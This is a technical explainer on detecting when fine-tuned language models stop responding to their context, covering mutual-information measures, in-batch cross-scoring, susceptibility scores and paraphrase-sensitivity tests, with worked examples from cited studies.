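# Detecting when a fine-tuned language model stops responding to its context

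## What it means for a model to stop responding to its context

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to other text. Its context is everything it receives before it responds: the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), the user's message, any documents, and the earlier turns of the conversation. Developers adapt a model to a particular job by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on far less material than it needed to learn language. Fine-tuning usually makes a model more useful, but it can also leave part of its behaviour fixed, so that the same tone, opinion or outline appears whatever the context contains. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mild case, in which the company rewarded goblin metaphors only under an optional "Nerdy" personality, but they also became more common in responses without it.

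### What fine-tuning changes

A language model defines a probability distribution over responses for each context. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given all the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes this distribution as π(y|x), where x is the prompt and y the response. Because the response is drawn at random, the same prompt can yield different responses. This variation differs from the variation in responses between prompts, and much of what follows depends on this distinction.

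Fine-tuning uses one or more methods to shift probability from some responses to others. One of these, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), uses example prompts with good responses and raises the probability of each token in those responses. The training loss normally excludes the prompt's tokens, so the model learns to write responses rather than predict what users write.

Preference training starts with pairs of responses to the same prompt, each labelled to show which response is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives a single score to a prompt and response. The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward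 model. For tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer, developers can use the result of the check as the reward in reinforcement learning instead of a learned score.

A model that chases reward without restraint can drift a long way from the model it started as. Most RLHF recipes therefore subtract a penalty, and the quantity to maximise becomes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

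Here r is the reward and π_ref is a saved copy of the model from before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's distribution over responses has moved from the saved copy's, and β sets how large the penalty for moving is.

None of these objectives contains a term that rewards differences between responses to different contexts. Dependence on the context has to come from the starting model, and it survives to the extent that the examples or rewards reinforce it. Fine-tuning is also meant to make some behavior uniform, such as answering briefly and then stopping, whatever the question. Lambert gives the example of an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. A base model (one without fine-tuning) supplies the name and then continues with text about state governors and fragments of web pages, whereas the fine-tuned Tülu 3 answers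 in two sentences and stops.

### One feature at a time

Input-insensitivity means that a feature of the response, such as its style, stance, template or reasoning, stays the same when a change in the context should alter it. The term applies to individual features rather than the whole model, so a model can answer every question correctly and still be input-insensitive in tone.

Lambert gives two replies that differ greatly in tone but little in content. Both answer a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One bluntly tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. The other calls the panic a normal reaction and suggests a single run-through and then rest. Suppose a model used the second tone both for this user and for someone who wanted a typing error fixed in a line of code. Its tone would not be responding to context, even though its content fully was, and a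 test that scored only the answers would not detect the problem.

In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language-model agents, which act over several steps. In some runs, nearly every output had the required format, but the reasoning inside it depended little on the task. The format should stay the same across tasks, so its consistency did not show whether the reasoning varied with the task as it should.

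### Entropy and mutual information

Information theory can measure how much a model's response depends on its prompt. We call the prompt X and the response Z, and measure uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

- The entropy H(Z) is an observer's uncertainty about the response when the observer does not know the prompt. It reflects the total variety of responses across all prompts.
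- The conditional entropy H(Z|X) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the prompt, averaged over prompts. This is within-prompt diversity.
- The mutual information I(X;Z) is the difference between them, the amount by which knowing the prompt reduces uncertainty about the response. This is input dependence.

Rearranged, the definition of mutual information gives the identity on which Wang and colleagues build their diagnosis:

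H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X)

The total variety in the responses is the part due to the prompts plus the part due to chance. Mutual information is also symmetric, so it measures how much reading a response reduces uncertainty about which prompt produced it.

A model receives one of two equally likely prompts and replies "yes" or "no". If it picks either reply with equal probability whatever the prompt, knowing the prompt doesn't help predict the reply. H(Z|X) and H(Z) are then both 1 bit, so I(X;Z) = 0. If the model instead always answers "yes" to the first prompt and "no" to the second, the prompt determines the reply, so H(Z|X) = 0. The two replies are still equally likely overall, so H(Z) is still 1 bit and I(X;Z) = 1 bit. In both cases, a tally of replies over many prompts would be about half "yes" and half "no".

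Most real losses are partial. If a model follows the prompt half the time and picks its reply by coin toss the other half, it gives the fitting reply three times in four, H(Z|X) is about 0.81 bits, and I(X;Z) is about 0.19 bits. Half the replies still come from the prompt, but about four fifths of the information is lost because a reader cannot tell which replies were coin tosses. More generally, if a share α of responses comes from a template that does not depend on the prompt, at most a fraction 1 − α of the original mutual information remains, and often much less.

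Z can be the whole response or just one feature of it, such as the tone, the stance or the first sentence. If both replies in the toy case have the same cheerful tone, the words may carry a full bit of information about the prompt while the tone carries none. A high figure for the whole response therefore doesn't show that any particular feature depends on the prompt.

### Four combinations of diversity and dependence

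Within-prompt diversity and input dependence can each be high or low, which gives four regimes. The names below come from Wang and colleagues, who use them to describe the reasoning text of agents. The numbers extend the toy case to as many as four replies, A to D. Where two replies are possible, each has a probability of one half.

| Regime | Prompt 1 gets | Prompt 2 gets | Within-prompt diversity | Input dependence | Total entropy |
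|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse reasoning | A or B | C or D | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Template collapse | A or B | A or B | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Compressed reasoning | always A | always B | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Low-entropy collapse | always A | always A | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Template collapse is hard to detect from entropy. Its within-prompt diversity equals that of diverse reasoning, so a developer who samples one prompt repeatedly will see varied answers and have no reason to suspect a problem. Its total entropy equals that of compressed reasoning, so pooling the answers to many prompts does not distinguish those two either. Developers commonly monitor entropy during reinforcement learning, and Wang and colleagues argue that this is why the collapse can go unnoticed. Compressed reasoning may not be a fault, since a problem such as a sum has one right answer and there is little to gain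 from varying it.

A model that merely repeated the prompt would have the maximum mutual information, so high dependence does not make a response good. The maximum depends on the set of prompts. Two equally likely prompts allow at most 1 bit and sixty-four allow 6, so figures from different sets are not directly comparable. Outside toy cases, mutual information has to be estimated, because nobody can list all possible responses and add up their probabilities.

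### Earlier work on generic replies

Earlier dialogue systems had this problem too. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) studied systems that gave replies such as "I don't know" regardless of the message. A network trained on film subtitles ranked that reply first for questions about what it was doing, its name and its age. Four stock replies made up 32% of its output, although only 0.45% of the training sentences contained "I don't know". The training objective, the likelihood of a reply given the message, partly explains the gap. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) points out that dull replies resemble one another more than diverse replies do. The probability of a specific answer is divided among many names or ages, which leaves the stock phrase as the most probable single reply. Li and colleagues instead scored each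 reply by its log-probability given the message minus a multiple of its log-probability regardless of the message. With a multiplier of one, this is the mutual-information score for that single message and reply. They applied the penalty only to the first few words to keep the output grammatical. On the subtitle data, the ratio of distinct words to total words rose from 0.0056 to 0.0184, and BLEU, a measure of overlap with human replies, rose from 1.28 to 1.74. The network was unchanged and its distribution already included more specific replies, ranked lower, so part of the problem was always choosing the most probable one. Later work, such as *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization* (2018), moved mutual information into the training objective.

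In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) explicitly distinguished between how much a fine-tuned model's outputs vary for a single input and how much they vary across inputs. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 inputs from a summarisation task and measured variety within each set of 16. They then pooled one summary per input and measured variety across inputs. Compared with supervised fine-tuning, RLHF sharply reduced variety for a single input and slightly reduced variety across inputs, on measures of both wording and meaning. A third measure, based on how often summaries contradicted one another, showed no meaningful difference. Initial tests on general instructions also showed no meaningful difference, but the measures were less suitable there because the outputs were longer.

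Kirk and colleagues read the drop across inputs as evidence that RLHF pulls a model towards one style of text whatever the input. The drop could also come from lower diversity within each prompt. Pooled variety corresponds to H(Z), and by the identity above, H(Z) falls whenever within-prompt diversity falls, even if dependence on the prompt is intact. Because their scores are not entropies, input dependence can't be calculated by subtracting the within-prompt score from the pooled one, so we don't know how much of it the models had lost.

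*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports a related narrowing in models trained by reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. The trained model gave fewer different answers than the base model, even to questions it had not yet solved. The proposed explanation is that the narrowing on solved questions carried over to the rest. This too is a loss of within-prompt diversity, but it shows that training on one set of prompts can change responses to another.

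### When a response should stay the same

A model is at fault when it ignores differences in context that should change its response. Much of its behavior should still stay the same across contexts. It should always be honest, for example, and it should name the same capital of France whether the user asks politely or curtly.

Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, tested this with two kinds of edits. "Should-Not-Change" edits alter the wording but keep the meaning, such as changing "How old are you" to "What's your age". "Should-Change" edits keep most of the words but alter the meaning, by negating the main verb or changing "install" to "uninstall". A model is over-sensitive if it reacts to the first kind and over-stable if it does not react to the second.

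One of Niu and Bansal's models, which gave technical support for Ubuntu, was too sensitive to paraphrase and not sensitive enough to negation. They scored its replies by how well the technical verbs and nouns matched those in the original human reply. On unedited messages, it scored 5.94 for verbs and 3.52 for nouns. Machine-written paraphrases lowered the scores to 4.25 and 2.48, although nothing of substance had changed. Negating the messages should have lowered the scores, since the original replies no longer fitted, but they barely changed, at 6.06 and 3.42. Further training on edited messages reduced both faults. Scores on paraphrased messages rose to 5.89 and 3.60, and scores on negated messages fell to 5.01 and 3.12.

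Mutual information on its own does not separate these cases, because a response that shifts with every rewording also reveals something about the prompt. Suppose M stands for whatever in the context ought to affect the feature in question. Provided that the context determines M, input dependence splits in two:

I(X;Z) = I(M;Z) + I(X;Z|M)

The first term measures dependence on what matters, M. The second measures dependence on everything else, which includes sensitivity to paraphrase. The total can stay the same while the first term shrinks and the second grows, so we have to define M before the total is very informative.

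A test that covers only one side can mislead, as it did with another of Niu and Bansal's models. This model played a game in which two programs, each with a private list, chat to find the one entry their lists share. None of the edits that had hurt the Ubuntu models' performance hurt this model's, so it seemed robust. Niu and Bansal then replaced the words of the messages with random ones, in one version leaving the named entities in place. They concluded that the model had been using the entities and ignoring the rest of the language.

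## Measuring dependence from the model's own probabilities

Developers can estimate how much a model's responses depend on its input by comparing the probability the model assigns to a response after the original prompt with the probability it assigns to the same response after other prompts. A response that is nearly as probable after another prompt carries little information about which prompt produced it. Wang and colleagues built their measures of template collapse on this comparison, which they call in-batch cross-scoring.

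### Cross-scoring

The method has three steps.

1. Sample G responses to each of P prompts. Wang and colleagues' main runs used 8 prompts with 16 responses each, which makes 128 responses.
2. Score every response under every prompt. The score L(i,k,j) is the log-probability of the k-th response to prompt i when prompt j comes before it. The model generates nothing new at this step. It processes the finished response, and the program adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens.
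3. For each response, take the score under its true prompt and subtract the logarithm of its average probability under all P prompts.

The result for one response is

d(i,k) = L(i,k,i) − log[ (1/P) Σ_j exp L(i,k,j) ]

The program uses the average in place of p(Z), the probability that an observer who does not know the prompt would assign to the response. It averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm. Averaging the log-probabilities instead would make the difference larger whenever the scores differ.

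Suppose there are two prompts, and a response has a log-likelihood of −20 under its true prompt and −26 under the other. The logarithm of its average probability under the two prompts is −20.69, which is 0.69 nats below its log-likelihood under the true prompt. A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits, so the difference is almost exactly one bit, the maximum possible with two prompts. If the log-likelihood under the other prompt is −20.1 instead, the logarithm of the average is −20.05 and the difference is only 0.05 nats.

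If both prompts were equally likely beforehand, these figures correspond by Bayes' rule to a probability of 99.8% for the true prompt in the first case and 52.5% in the second. A model that produces responses of the second kind will produce almost as many that are slightly more probable under the wrong prompt, and each of those contributes about −0.05 nats. The average over many such responses is about 0.001 nats, so the figure for a single response means little.

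In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the "prompt" was everything the agent had received or written before a given turn, and the "response" was its reasoning in that turn, excluding the action it chose. Some versions of the measure use only the first turn, and others sample from all turns. Later turns are harder to interpret because the context includes the agent's own earlier reasoning, so a passage can match its context merely by resembling what the agent wrote before.

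### From the scores to one number

Retrieval accuracy is the simplest summary. In *Understanding Reasoning Collapse in Multi-Turn Agent Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier account of the work, each response serves as a search query that should find its source prompt in the batch. The formula is

Accuracy = (1/PG) Σ_i Σ_k 1[ argmax_j L(i,k,j) = i ]

The bracket equals 1 if the true prompt gives the response its highest score and 0 otherwise. If responses stop depending on the prompt, accuracy falls to chance, which is 1/P for P prompts, or 12.5% for 8 and 1.56% for 64. A looser version counts a hit when the true prompt is among the k highest-scoring prompts. k must be well below P, since every response is a hit when k equals P.

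Accuracy is easy to interpret because its chance level is known, but it ignores margins. Both responses in the two-prompt example count as hits, although the second was close to chance. Accuracy is also noisy in small batches. With 128 independent responses and a true rate of 12.5%, its standard deviation is about 3 percentage points, but responses to the same prompt are not fully independent.

Retrieval accuracy between chance and 100% suggests partial collapse. In a baseline run on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, Wang and colleagues recorded an accuracy of 54% at the step where task performance peaked. If the batch held their usual eight prompts, and every response was either clearly identifiable with its prompt or a pure template, then about 53% of the responses were templates. The other 47% would all be matched correctly, as would an eighth of the templates by chance. Real responses will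 not divide so cleanly, so this is only a rough estimate.

The other summaries keep the margins. The per-sequence estimate is the plain average of the differences:

I_seq = (1/PG) Σ_i Σ_k d(i,k)

The per-token estimate first divides each difference by the number of tokens in the response, |Z(i,k)|:

I_tok = (1/PG) Σ_i Σ_k d(i,k) / |Z(i,k)|

Wang and colleagues' preferred continuous measure divides the per-token estimate by a running standard deviation:

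I_norm = I_tok / (σ_EMA + ε), where σ_EMA(t) = α σ_EMA(t−1) + (1−α) σ_batch(t)

Here t is the training step, and σ_batch is the standard deviation, across the batch, of the per-token logarithm of the average probability. α is 0.9, and ε, which prevents division by zero, is 0.001. EMA stands for exponential moving average, and it smooths only the denominator. Suppose the per-token estimate is steady at 0.02 and the standard deviation has been 0.20, but rises to 0.40 in one unusual batch. Dividing by that batch's own standard deviation would halve the measure, from about 0.10 to 0.05. With the moving average, the denominator rises only to 0.22 and the measure falls to about 0.09.

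The normalised measure is no longer in nats, and it can change when the spread changes, even if dependence does not. It is therefore better suited to following one training run than to comparing models. Wang and colleagues tracked these measures during training and found that retrieval accuracy fell before task success did. Their label "MI proxy" needs care because they define it as retrieval accuracy in one set of experiments but report a value of 1.80 in another, which is too high to be an accuracy.

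### The ceiling at log P

No response can contribute more than log P to the per-sequence estimate. The sum over prompts includes the true prompt, and all its other terms are positive, so

(1/P) Σ_j exp L(i,k,j) ≥ (1/P) exp L(i,k,i)

Taking logarithms turns the right-hand side into L(i,k,i) − log P. Subtracting each side from L(i,k,i) reverses the inequality and leaves d(i,k) ≤ log P. The average of these differences is therefore also at most log P. For the per-token estimate, each response's difference is at most log P divided by the response's length.

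| Prompts in the batch | Chance accuracy | Ceiling (nats) | Scores needed for 128 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.69 | 256 |
| 8 | 12.5% | 2.08 | 1,024 |
| 64 | 1.56% | 4.16 | 8,192 |
| 128 | 0.78% | 4.85 | 16,384 |

With eight prompts, the estimate cannot exceed about 2.08 nats, so a model whose responses carry 5 nats of information about the prompt and one whose responses carry 50 can both score close to that ceiling. A small batch can therefore show that responses have become hard to tell apart, but an estimate near the ceiling does not rule out a large loss of dependence. Larger batches raise the ceiling slowly, since going from 8 prompts to 64 multiplies the number of scores by eight and only doubles the ceiling.

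Real responses probably carry far more than 2 nats of information about their prompts. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) measured how much the prompt in existing prompt-response pairs raised a model's log-probability for the response, compared with an empty prompt. For a selection of models on two instruction datasets, the average gain ranged from about 38 to 112 nats. These gains are not direct estimates of mutual information, because the baseline is an empty prompt rather than an average over prompts. But an estimate with a ceiling of even 38 nats would need about 3 × 10^16 prompts.

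Poole, Ozair and colleagues derived the per-sequence formula in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) for learning compact representations of data, before it was used on language-model agents. They proved that its expected value over random batches never exceeds the true mutual information. The true prompt is always one of the P prompts in the average, so it gets far more weight than its share of all the prompts users might send. This makes the response look less surprising to an observer who does not know the prompt, which lowers the estimate.

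Leaving the true prompt out and averaging over the other P − 1 reverses the bias, giving an upper estimate whose expected value is never below the true mutual information. In the two-prompt example, the first response contributes 0.69 nats to the lower estimate and 6 to the upper one, while the second contributes 0.05 and 0.1. The two estimates therefore give a fairly narrow range for weak dependence and a wide one for strong dependence. Poole and colleagues advise large batches when dependence is high. The upper estimate is unbounded, so a few responses that are extremely improbable under the other prompts can dominate it. *CLUB* (2020) reports numerical instability for a variant of this upper bound that uses approximate conditional probabilities.

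### What distorts the number

The choice of prompts has a large effect on the results. If a batch of eight consists of four pairs of near-duplicates, even a model that follows its prompts perfectly will get a retrieval accuracy of about 50% and a per-sequence estimate of log 4, or 1.39 nats, because each response fits two prompts equally well. If the prompts are very different, such as one about tax and another about baking, a few topic words are enough to identify the source of each response, and the estimate reaches its maximum even if every response follows the same outline.

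Oyama and colleagues' results show that training can increase a model's measured dependence on the prompt for one set of prompts and decrease it for another. They compared a version of Tulu 3 before and after preference training with DPO. The average gain in a response's log-probability from seeing the prompt rose from 97.3 to 99.6 nats on Tulu 3's own instruction data, but fell from 45.3 to 38.1 on another dataset, Infinity-Instruct. The model did not write these responses, so the figures measure how well it could use a prompt to predict a given text, which may differ from how much its own responses vary with the prompt.

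Response length distorts the two estimates in opposite directions. For example, if every token in a batch of eight is 0.05 nats more probable under the true prompt than under each of the other seven prompts, a 20-token response has a per-sequence value of 0.81 nats and a per-token value of 0.040. For a 200-token response, the per-sequence value is 2.08 and the per-token value is 0.010. The longer response appears to depend more on the prompt by the per-sequence estimate and much less by the per-token estimate, although the effect on each token is identical.

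This matters because length often changes during training. Reasoning became shorter in all eight environments that Wang and colleagues examined. When responses are near the ceiling, halving their length doubles the per-token estimate, which could hide a real loss of dependence. Recording length alongside both estimates, or comparing responses cut to the same number of tokens, is safer.

All of these measures can fail when a response restates the prompt. A model might begin every answer with a line like "You are asking whether to buy a flat in Leeds" and then give the same advice it gives everyone. The opening makes the response easy to match to its prompt, so retrieval accuracy is perfect and the per-sequence estimate reaches its maximum. Wang and colleagues exclude action tokens and formatting markers, but they still count any description of the puzzle in the reasoning.

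One apparent remedy is to keep the restatement in place and score only the words after it. Write R for the restatement and S for the rest. The chain rule for mutual information gives

I(X;Z) = I(X;R) + I(X;S|R)

Scoring only the later words estimates the second term. But the model can get the topic from the restatement whichever prompt comes before it, so advice that was fully specific to the flat in Leeds might look independent of the prompt. A better test uses prompts that share a topic and differ only in a detail that ought to change the advice, such as the buyer's income. A developer would still have to check that the restatement doesn't repeat that detail.

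The estimate is also distorted when the probabilities used for scoring differ from those that produced the responses. This happens if developers sample at a low temperature, which favours likely tokens, but score at the normal one, or if they use a separate model as the scorer. Wang and colleagues warn that the result is then a proxy and does not generally equal the mutual information. A mismatched scorer can only lower the expected value of the per-sequence estimate, because it guesses the source less accurately, so a low reading may reflect a poor scorer. During training, a fixed scorer has the advantage that any change in the estimate must come from the responses.

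### Access and computation

Cross-scoring needs the log-probability of text the developer supplies, given a prompt the developer chooses. Anyone training a model or with access to its weights can get this. A service that returns only text, or gives probabilities only for the tokens it generates, is not enough.

The number of scores is P²G, or 1,024 in Wang and colleagues' main setting, which uses eight prompts. The measures reuse responses from training, so they need no extra generation. But ordinary training does not score responses under the wrong prompts, so these 896 scores require extra computation, although Wang and colleagues say that no additional model or inference pass is needed. Each score takes a single pass over a finished response, which is much faster than generating one token by token, and the program can process each prompt once and reuse the result.

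Computing time also depends on how the pairs are arranged. *ENIGMA* (2025) describes a training method that rewards mutual information between a written principle and the response, with the same kind of logarithmic ceiling. Comparing principles and responses in separate blocks for each question made each training step about ten times slower. Comparing them within the existing batch reduced the time per step to 1.0 to 1.2 times that of ordinary reinforcement learning. These figures do not apply directly to methods that rescore whole responses, because *ENIGMA* compares compressed representations instead.

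Where probabilities are unavailable, a possible substitute is to ask a model to match inputs to labels. *PromptNCE* (2026) describes a task in which a language model is given an input and must pick the true label from among distractors. If the distractors follow the overall distribution of labels, the ideal probability of each choice is proportional to p(y|x)/p(y). The logarithm of that probability is the pointwise mutual information plus a constant shared by all the candidates. However, the result reflects the judging model's estimate of how well the input and label fit together, and the judging model may not be the one that wrote the response.

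### Susceptibility scores

A related family of measures holds the question fixed and varies only the text before it. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, wanted to know when a model answers from its context and when from what it learned in training. They defined two scores for a context c, a question q and an answer A:

persuasion(c, q) = KL( p(A|c,q) ‖ p(A|q) )

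susceptibility(q) = Σ_c p(c) · persuasion(c, q) = I(C; A | q)

The persuasion score measures how far one context moves the distribution of answers. Susceptibility is the average persuasion score over contexts, and it equals the mutual information between context and answer for that question. A susceptibility of zero means the contexts make no difference to the distribution of answers.

Du and colleagues used questions on 122 kinds of fact, such as capitals and birthplaces, with 100 real or invented entities for each. Before the questions they placed 600 short contexts, split equally among plain, emphatic and negated statements. To keep the calculation manageable, they looked only at the next token, so the score covers the start of an answer and does not measure later tone or structure. For at least 95% of open questions in the Pythia models they tested, contexts that mentioned the entity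 changed the answers more than contexts that did not. In one model they studied closely, questions about familiar entities had lower susceptibility.

Susceptibility equals mutual information only if p(A|q) is the average over contexts. Later papers describe the score roughly as if the baseline were the model's answer with no context, which is an easy substitution to make but can give a very different result. If a model says "yes" 90% of the time after every context but only 10% of the time without one, its answers do not depend on which context it received, so the mutual information is zero. The score with the no-context baseline is 1.76 nats. Oyama and colleagues' empty-prompt baseline would be open to the same error if a developer applied it to a model's own responses, since a template that appears after every real prompt might not appear after an empty one. They compared the two baselines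 across 26 models, using existing responses and ten shuffled prompts for each. The estimates had a correlation of 0.81, or 0.69 when they compared only the models' ranks. The empty-prompt baseline preserves much of the ordering, but it is a weak basis for an absolute claim about collapse.

Running 600 contexts for every question takes a lot of computation. *Efficiently Computing Susceptibility to Context in Language Models* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2024) replaces the sampling with a calculation from gradients. Its measure, Fisher susceptibility, is how quickly the answer distribution changes when the numbers that represent the question change slightly in any direction. It was about 70 times faster to compute than sampling 256 contexts. For the instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, its rank correlation with the sampled score was 0.76 on open questions but only 0.47 on yes-or-no questions.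 Unlike the sampled score, Fisher susceptibility was no lower for well-known entities.

The shortcut assumes that contexts push the representation equally in all directions, an assumption that Liu and colleagues acknowledge has no theoretical basis. This is a serious limitation for detecting input-insensitivity, because the measure would still be high for a model that responded strongly to tiny changes in wording but not to the instructions that matter.

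Mutual information and KL divergence also measure only how much the answers moved, not in which direction. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) introduces a targeted persuasion score, which measures how much closer the context brings the model to a chosen target answer. In the simplest version, the score is the change in the target's probability, from −1 to 1. Another version accounts for how similar the answers are, so if the target is a five-star film rating, moving from one star to four counts for more than moving from one to two. In a test on official languages, some contexts greatly raised the probability of the answer they suggested without making it the model's top choice, a change that reading the answers alone would miss. The score requires the developer to decide in advance what each context should change, as does a test for input-insensitivity.

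### Separating meaning from wording

Rewording a request without changing its meaning should ideally leave the probability of a response unchanged. *POSIX* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2024) tests this by applying cross-scoring to different wordings of the same request. It takes the response to each wording, measures the absolute change in its log-probability under every other wording, and divides by the response's length. A low average means low paraphrase sensitivity. On open-ended requests, paraphrasing gave a score of 0.25 for the base version of Llama 2 7B and 0.66 for its chat version, or changes in probability by factors of roughly 1.3 and 1.9 per token, so fine-tuning had made that model more sensitive to wording. A model with complete template collapse would score close to zero, the best possible result, so a low score is reassuring only if the model also responds to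 changes in meaning.

One batch can test both. Suppose it contains several questions with R wordings of each, and let A(i,k) be the average probability of a response under the R wordings of its own question. The difference d(i,k) then splits into two parts:

d(i,k) = { log A(i,k) − log[ (1/P) Σ_j exp L(i,k,j) ] } + { L(i,k,i) − log A(i,k) }

The average of the first part over responses estimates I(M;Z), where M is the question the user asked. The average of the second part estimates I(X;Z|M), the dependence on wording. With four questions and two wordings of each, the first average is at most log 4 and the second is at most log 2.

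## Measuring dependence from outputs alone

Many developers see only the text a model returns, because the service they use does not supply the log-probabilities that cross-scoring needs. They can still test for input-insensitivity by changing one thing in a prompt and checking whether the response changes as it should. They need some pairs of prompts that differ in meaning and others that differ only in wording, as in Niu and Bansal's tests.

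### Two sets of pairs

Suppose a user writes, "My father died this morning. Please help me email my manager." Replacing "father" with "laptop" should remove the condolences from the model's reply, while replacing "died" with "passed away" should leave them in place. Both edits are small, so the size of the edit cannot explain a difference between the results.

For each pair, the developer writes down in advance which feature should change and in which direction, because anyone who looks for a difference between two long responses afterwards will find one. The table shows the test's two figures for four idealised models.

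| Model | Feature changes when the meaning changes | Feature stays the same when only the wording changes |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the meaning | 100% | 100% |
| Ignores the prompt | 0% | 100% |
| Reacts to every edit | 100% | 0% |
| Reacts only to wording | 0% | 0% |

A consistency test measures only how often the output stays the same after prompt edits that should not change it, so a model that ignores its prompt gets a perfect score. Averaging this score with the score on edits that should change the output does not help much. A model that ignores the prompt and one that reacts to every edit both average 50%, although they need opposite corrections.

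### One feature, worked through

Suppose a model reassures the user in 95% of its replies to a message about a bereavement and in 90% of its replies to a question about a spreadsheet. If the two prompts are equally likely and the rates are p and q, the mutual information between the prompt and the presence of reassurance is

I = H((p + q)/2) − [H(p) + H(q)]/2, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

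The overall rate of reassurance is 92.5%, which has an entropy of 0.384 bits. Knowing the prompt reduces the average entropy to 0.378 bits, so the prompt accounts for only about 0.007 bits.

Now suppose the model reassures only 10% of the spreadsheet users. The overall rate is 52.5%, with an entropy of 0.998 bits, and the mutual information is about 0.62 bits. Within-prompt diversity does not distinguish the two models. It is still 0.378 bits, because a 10% rate has the same entropy as a 90% rate.

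A model that reassured 95% of the spreadsheet users and 10% of the bereaved would also score 0.62 bits, so the score should appear with the two rates.

Chance variation can also make a single pair of replies misleading. In the first case, replies to the two prompts differ in reassurance 14% of the time, barely more than the 13.75% average for two replies to the same prompt. In the second case, replies to the two prompts differ 86% of the time, and the same-prompt average is again 13.75%. The difference between the different-prompt and same-prompt rates is (p − q)², where p and q are the probabilities of reassurance under each prompt. The developer can therefore repeat each prompt to measure how much disagreement comes from chance.

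Small differences take many samples to detect. A gap between 95% and 90% reaches the usual 5% significance threshold at about 210 replies per prompt, whereas ten or so are enough to show a gap between 95% and 10%. Small samples also inflate estimates of mutual information. With 20 replies per prompt, chance alone adds roughly 0.02 bits, which is more than the true value for the gap between 95% and 90%. A developer can estimate this inflation by shuffling the labels that link replies to prompts and recalculating.

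Testing several wordings of each prompt separates dependence on meaning from dependence on wording. Suppose the model reassures 95% of the time after one wording of the bereavement message, 55% of the time after another, and 10% of the time after either of two wordings of the spreadsheet question. If all four prompts are equally likely, the topic accounts for 0.34 bits of the dependence and the wording for another 0.09. Reporting only the total of 0.43 bits would not show that some of the dependence comes from wording.

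The same calculation works for any feature a reader can label, such as the persona a model adopts when giving advice. However, if the pairs differ only in the user's opinion, a change in a factual answer is a sign of sycophancy.

### Paraphrase sensitivity before and after fine-tuning

In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) tested the same models before and after supervised fine-tuning. The task was to judge whether a passage answers a search query, and Choi used the judgements to rank 100 candidate passages for each query. The main experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Choi trained each on 10,000 query-passage pairs under one fixed instruction, then tested it under ten paraphrases, none identical to the training instruction.

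Sensitivity here is the standard deviation of the ranking score, nDCG@10, across the ten paraphrases. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant passages are near the top of the list. Choi repeated the training with a short instruction and with one that defined relevance in detail.

| Model size | Before fine-tuning | After, short instruction | After, detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
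| 1.7 billion | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 |
| 4 billion | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 |
| 8 billion | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 |

Sensitivity fell by 54% to 71% at the two smaller model sizes. The result for the largest model is unclear. Its sensitivity fell by 31% with one training instruction and rose by 50% with the other, but the confidence intervals for both changes included zero. The difference between the two instructions was statistically reliable (0.0103, 95% interval 0.0021 to 0.0173). Choi found a similar difference in Gemma 2 9B that was not statistically reliable, and none in Mistral 7B.

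The smallest model's scores rose under every paraphrase of the instruction, and rose most under those that had worked worst. With the short training instruction, the lowest score rose from 0.20 to 0.48 and the highest from 0.48 to 0.54. This fall in sensitivity to wording could mean that the model had learned to understand varied instructions, or that it had learned to judge relevance regardless of the instruction. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations because all ten paraphrases called for the same judgement, and it had no control in which the instruction's meaning changed.

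The fine-tuned model's higher ranking scores show that it still uses the queries and passages, but it may be ignoring the instruction. A control could keep the queries and passages but change the instruction, either by asking whether the passage contains a date or by swapping the meanings of the two labels. If the model still gave its old relevance judgements, its low paraphrase sensitivity would be a sign that it was ignoring the instruction.

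The scoring method also affects the result. On a second task, judging whether products matched a search, Choi scored the 8-billion-parameter model both by the label it wrote (free generation) and by which of the two labels it gave the higher probability (forced choice). Under free generation, sensitivity rose from 0.0121 to 0.0141 or 0.0171, depending on the training instruction. Under forced choice, it went from 0.0136 to 0.0119 or 0.0138. More than 99.8% of the written labels were valid, so formatting errors do not explain the disagreement. The differences are only a few thousandths, so they are better evidence that the scoring method matters than that sensitivity rose or fell.

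The spread of average scores can also miss changes on individual questions. Suppose two wordings each lead to 50 correct answers out of 100, but on opposite halves of the questions. The averages are identical, so the measured sensitivity is zero, even though every answer switched between right and wrong. Comparing responses one example at a time reveals these changes. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), the interaction between the phrasing and the example accounted for 54% of the variability per example across four models, and for more than 70% on some tasks. Training on several phrasings of each instruction raised average accuracy but did not reliably reduce this variability.

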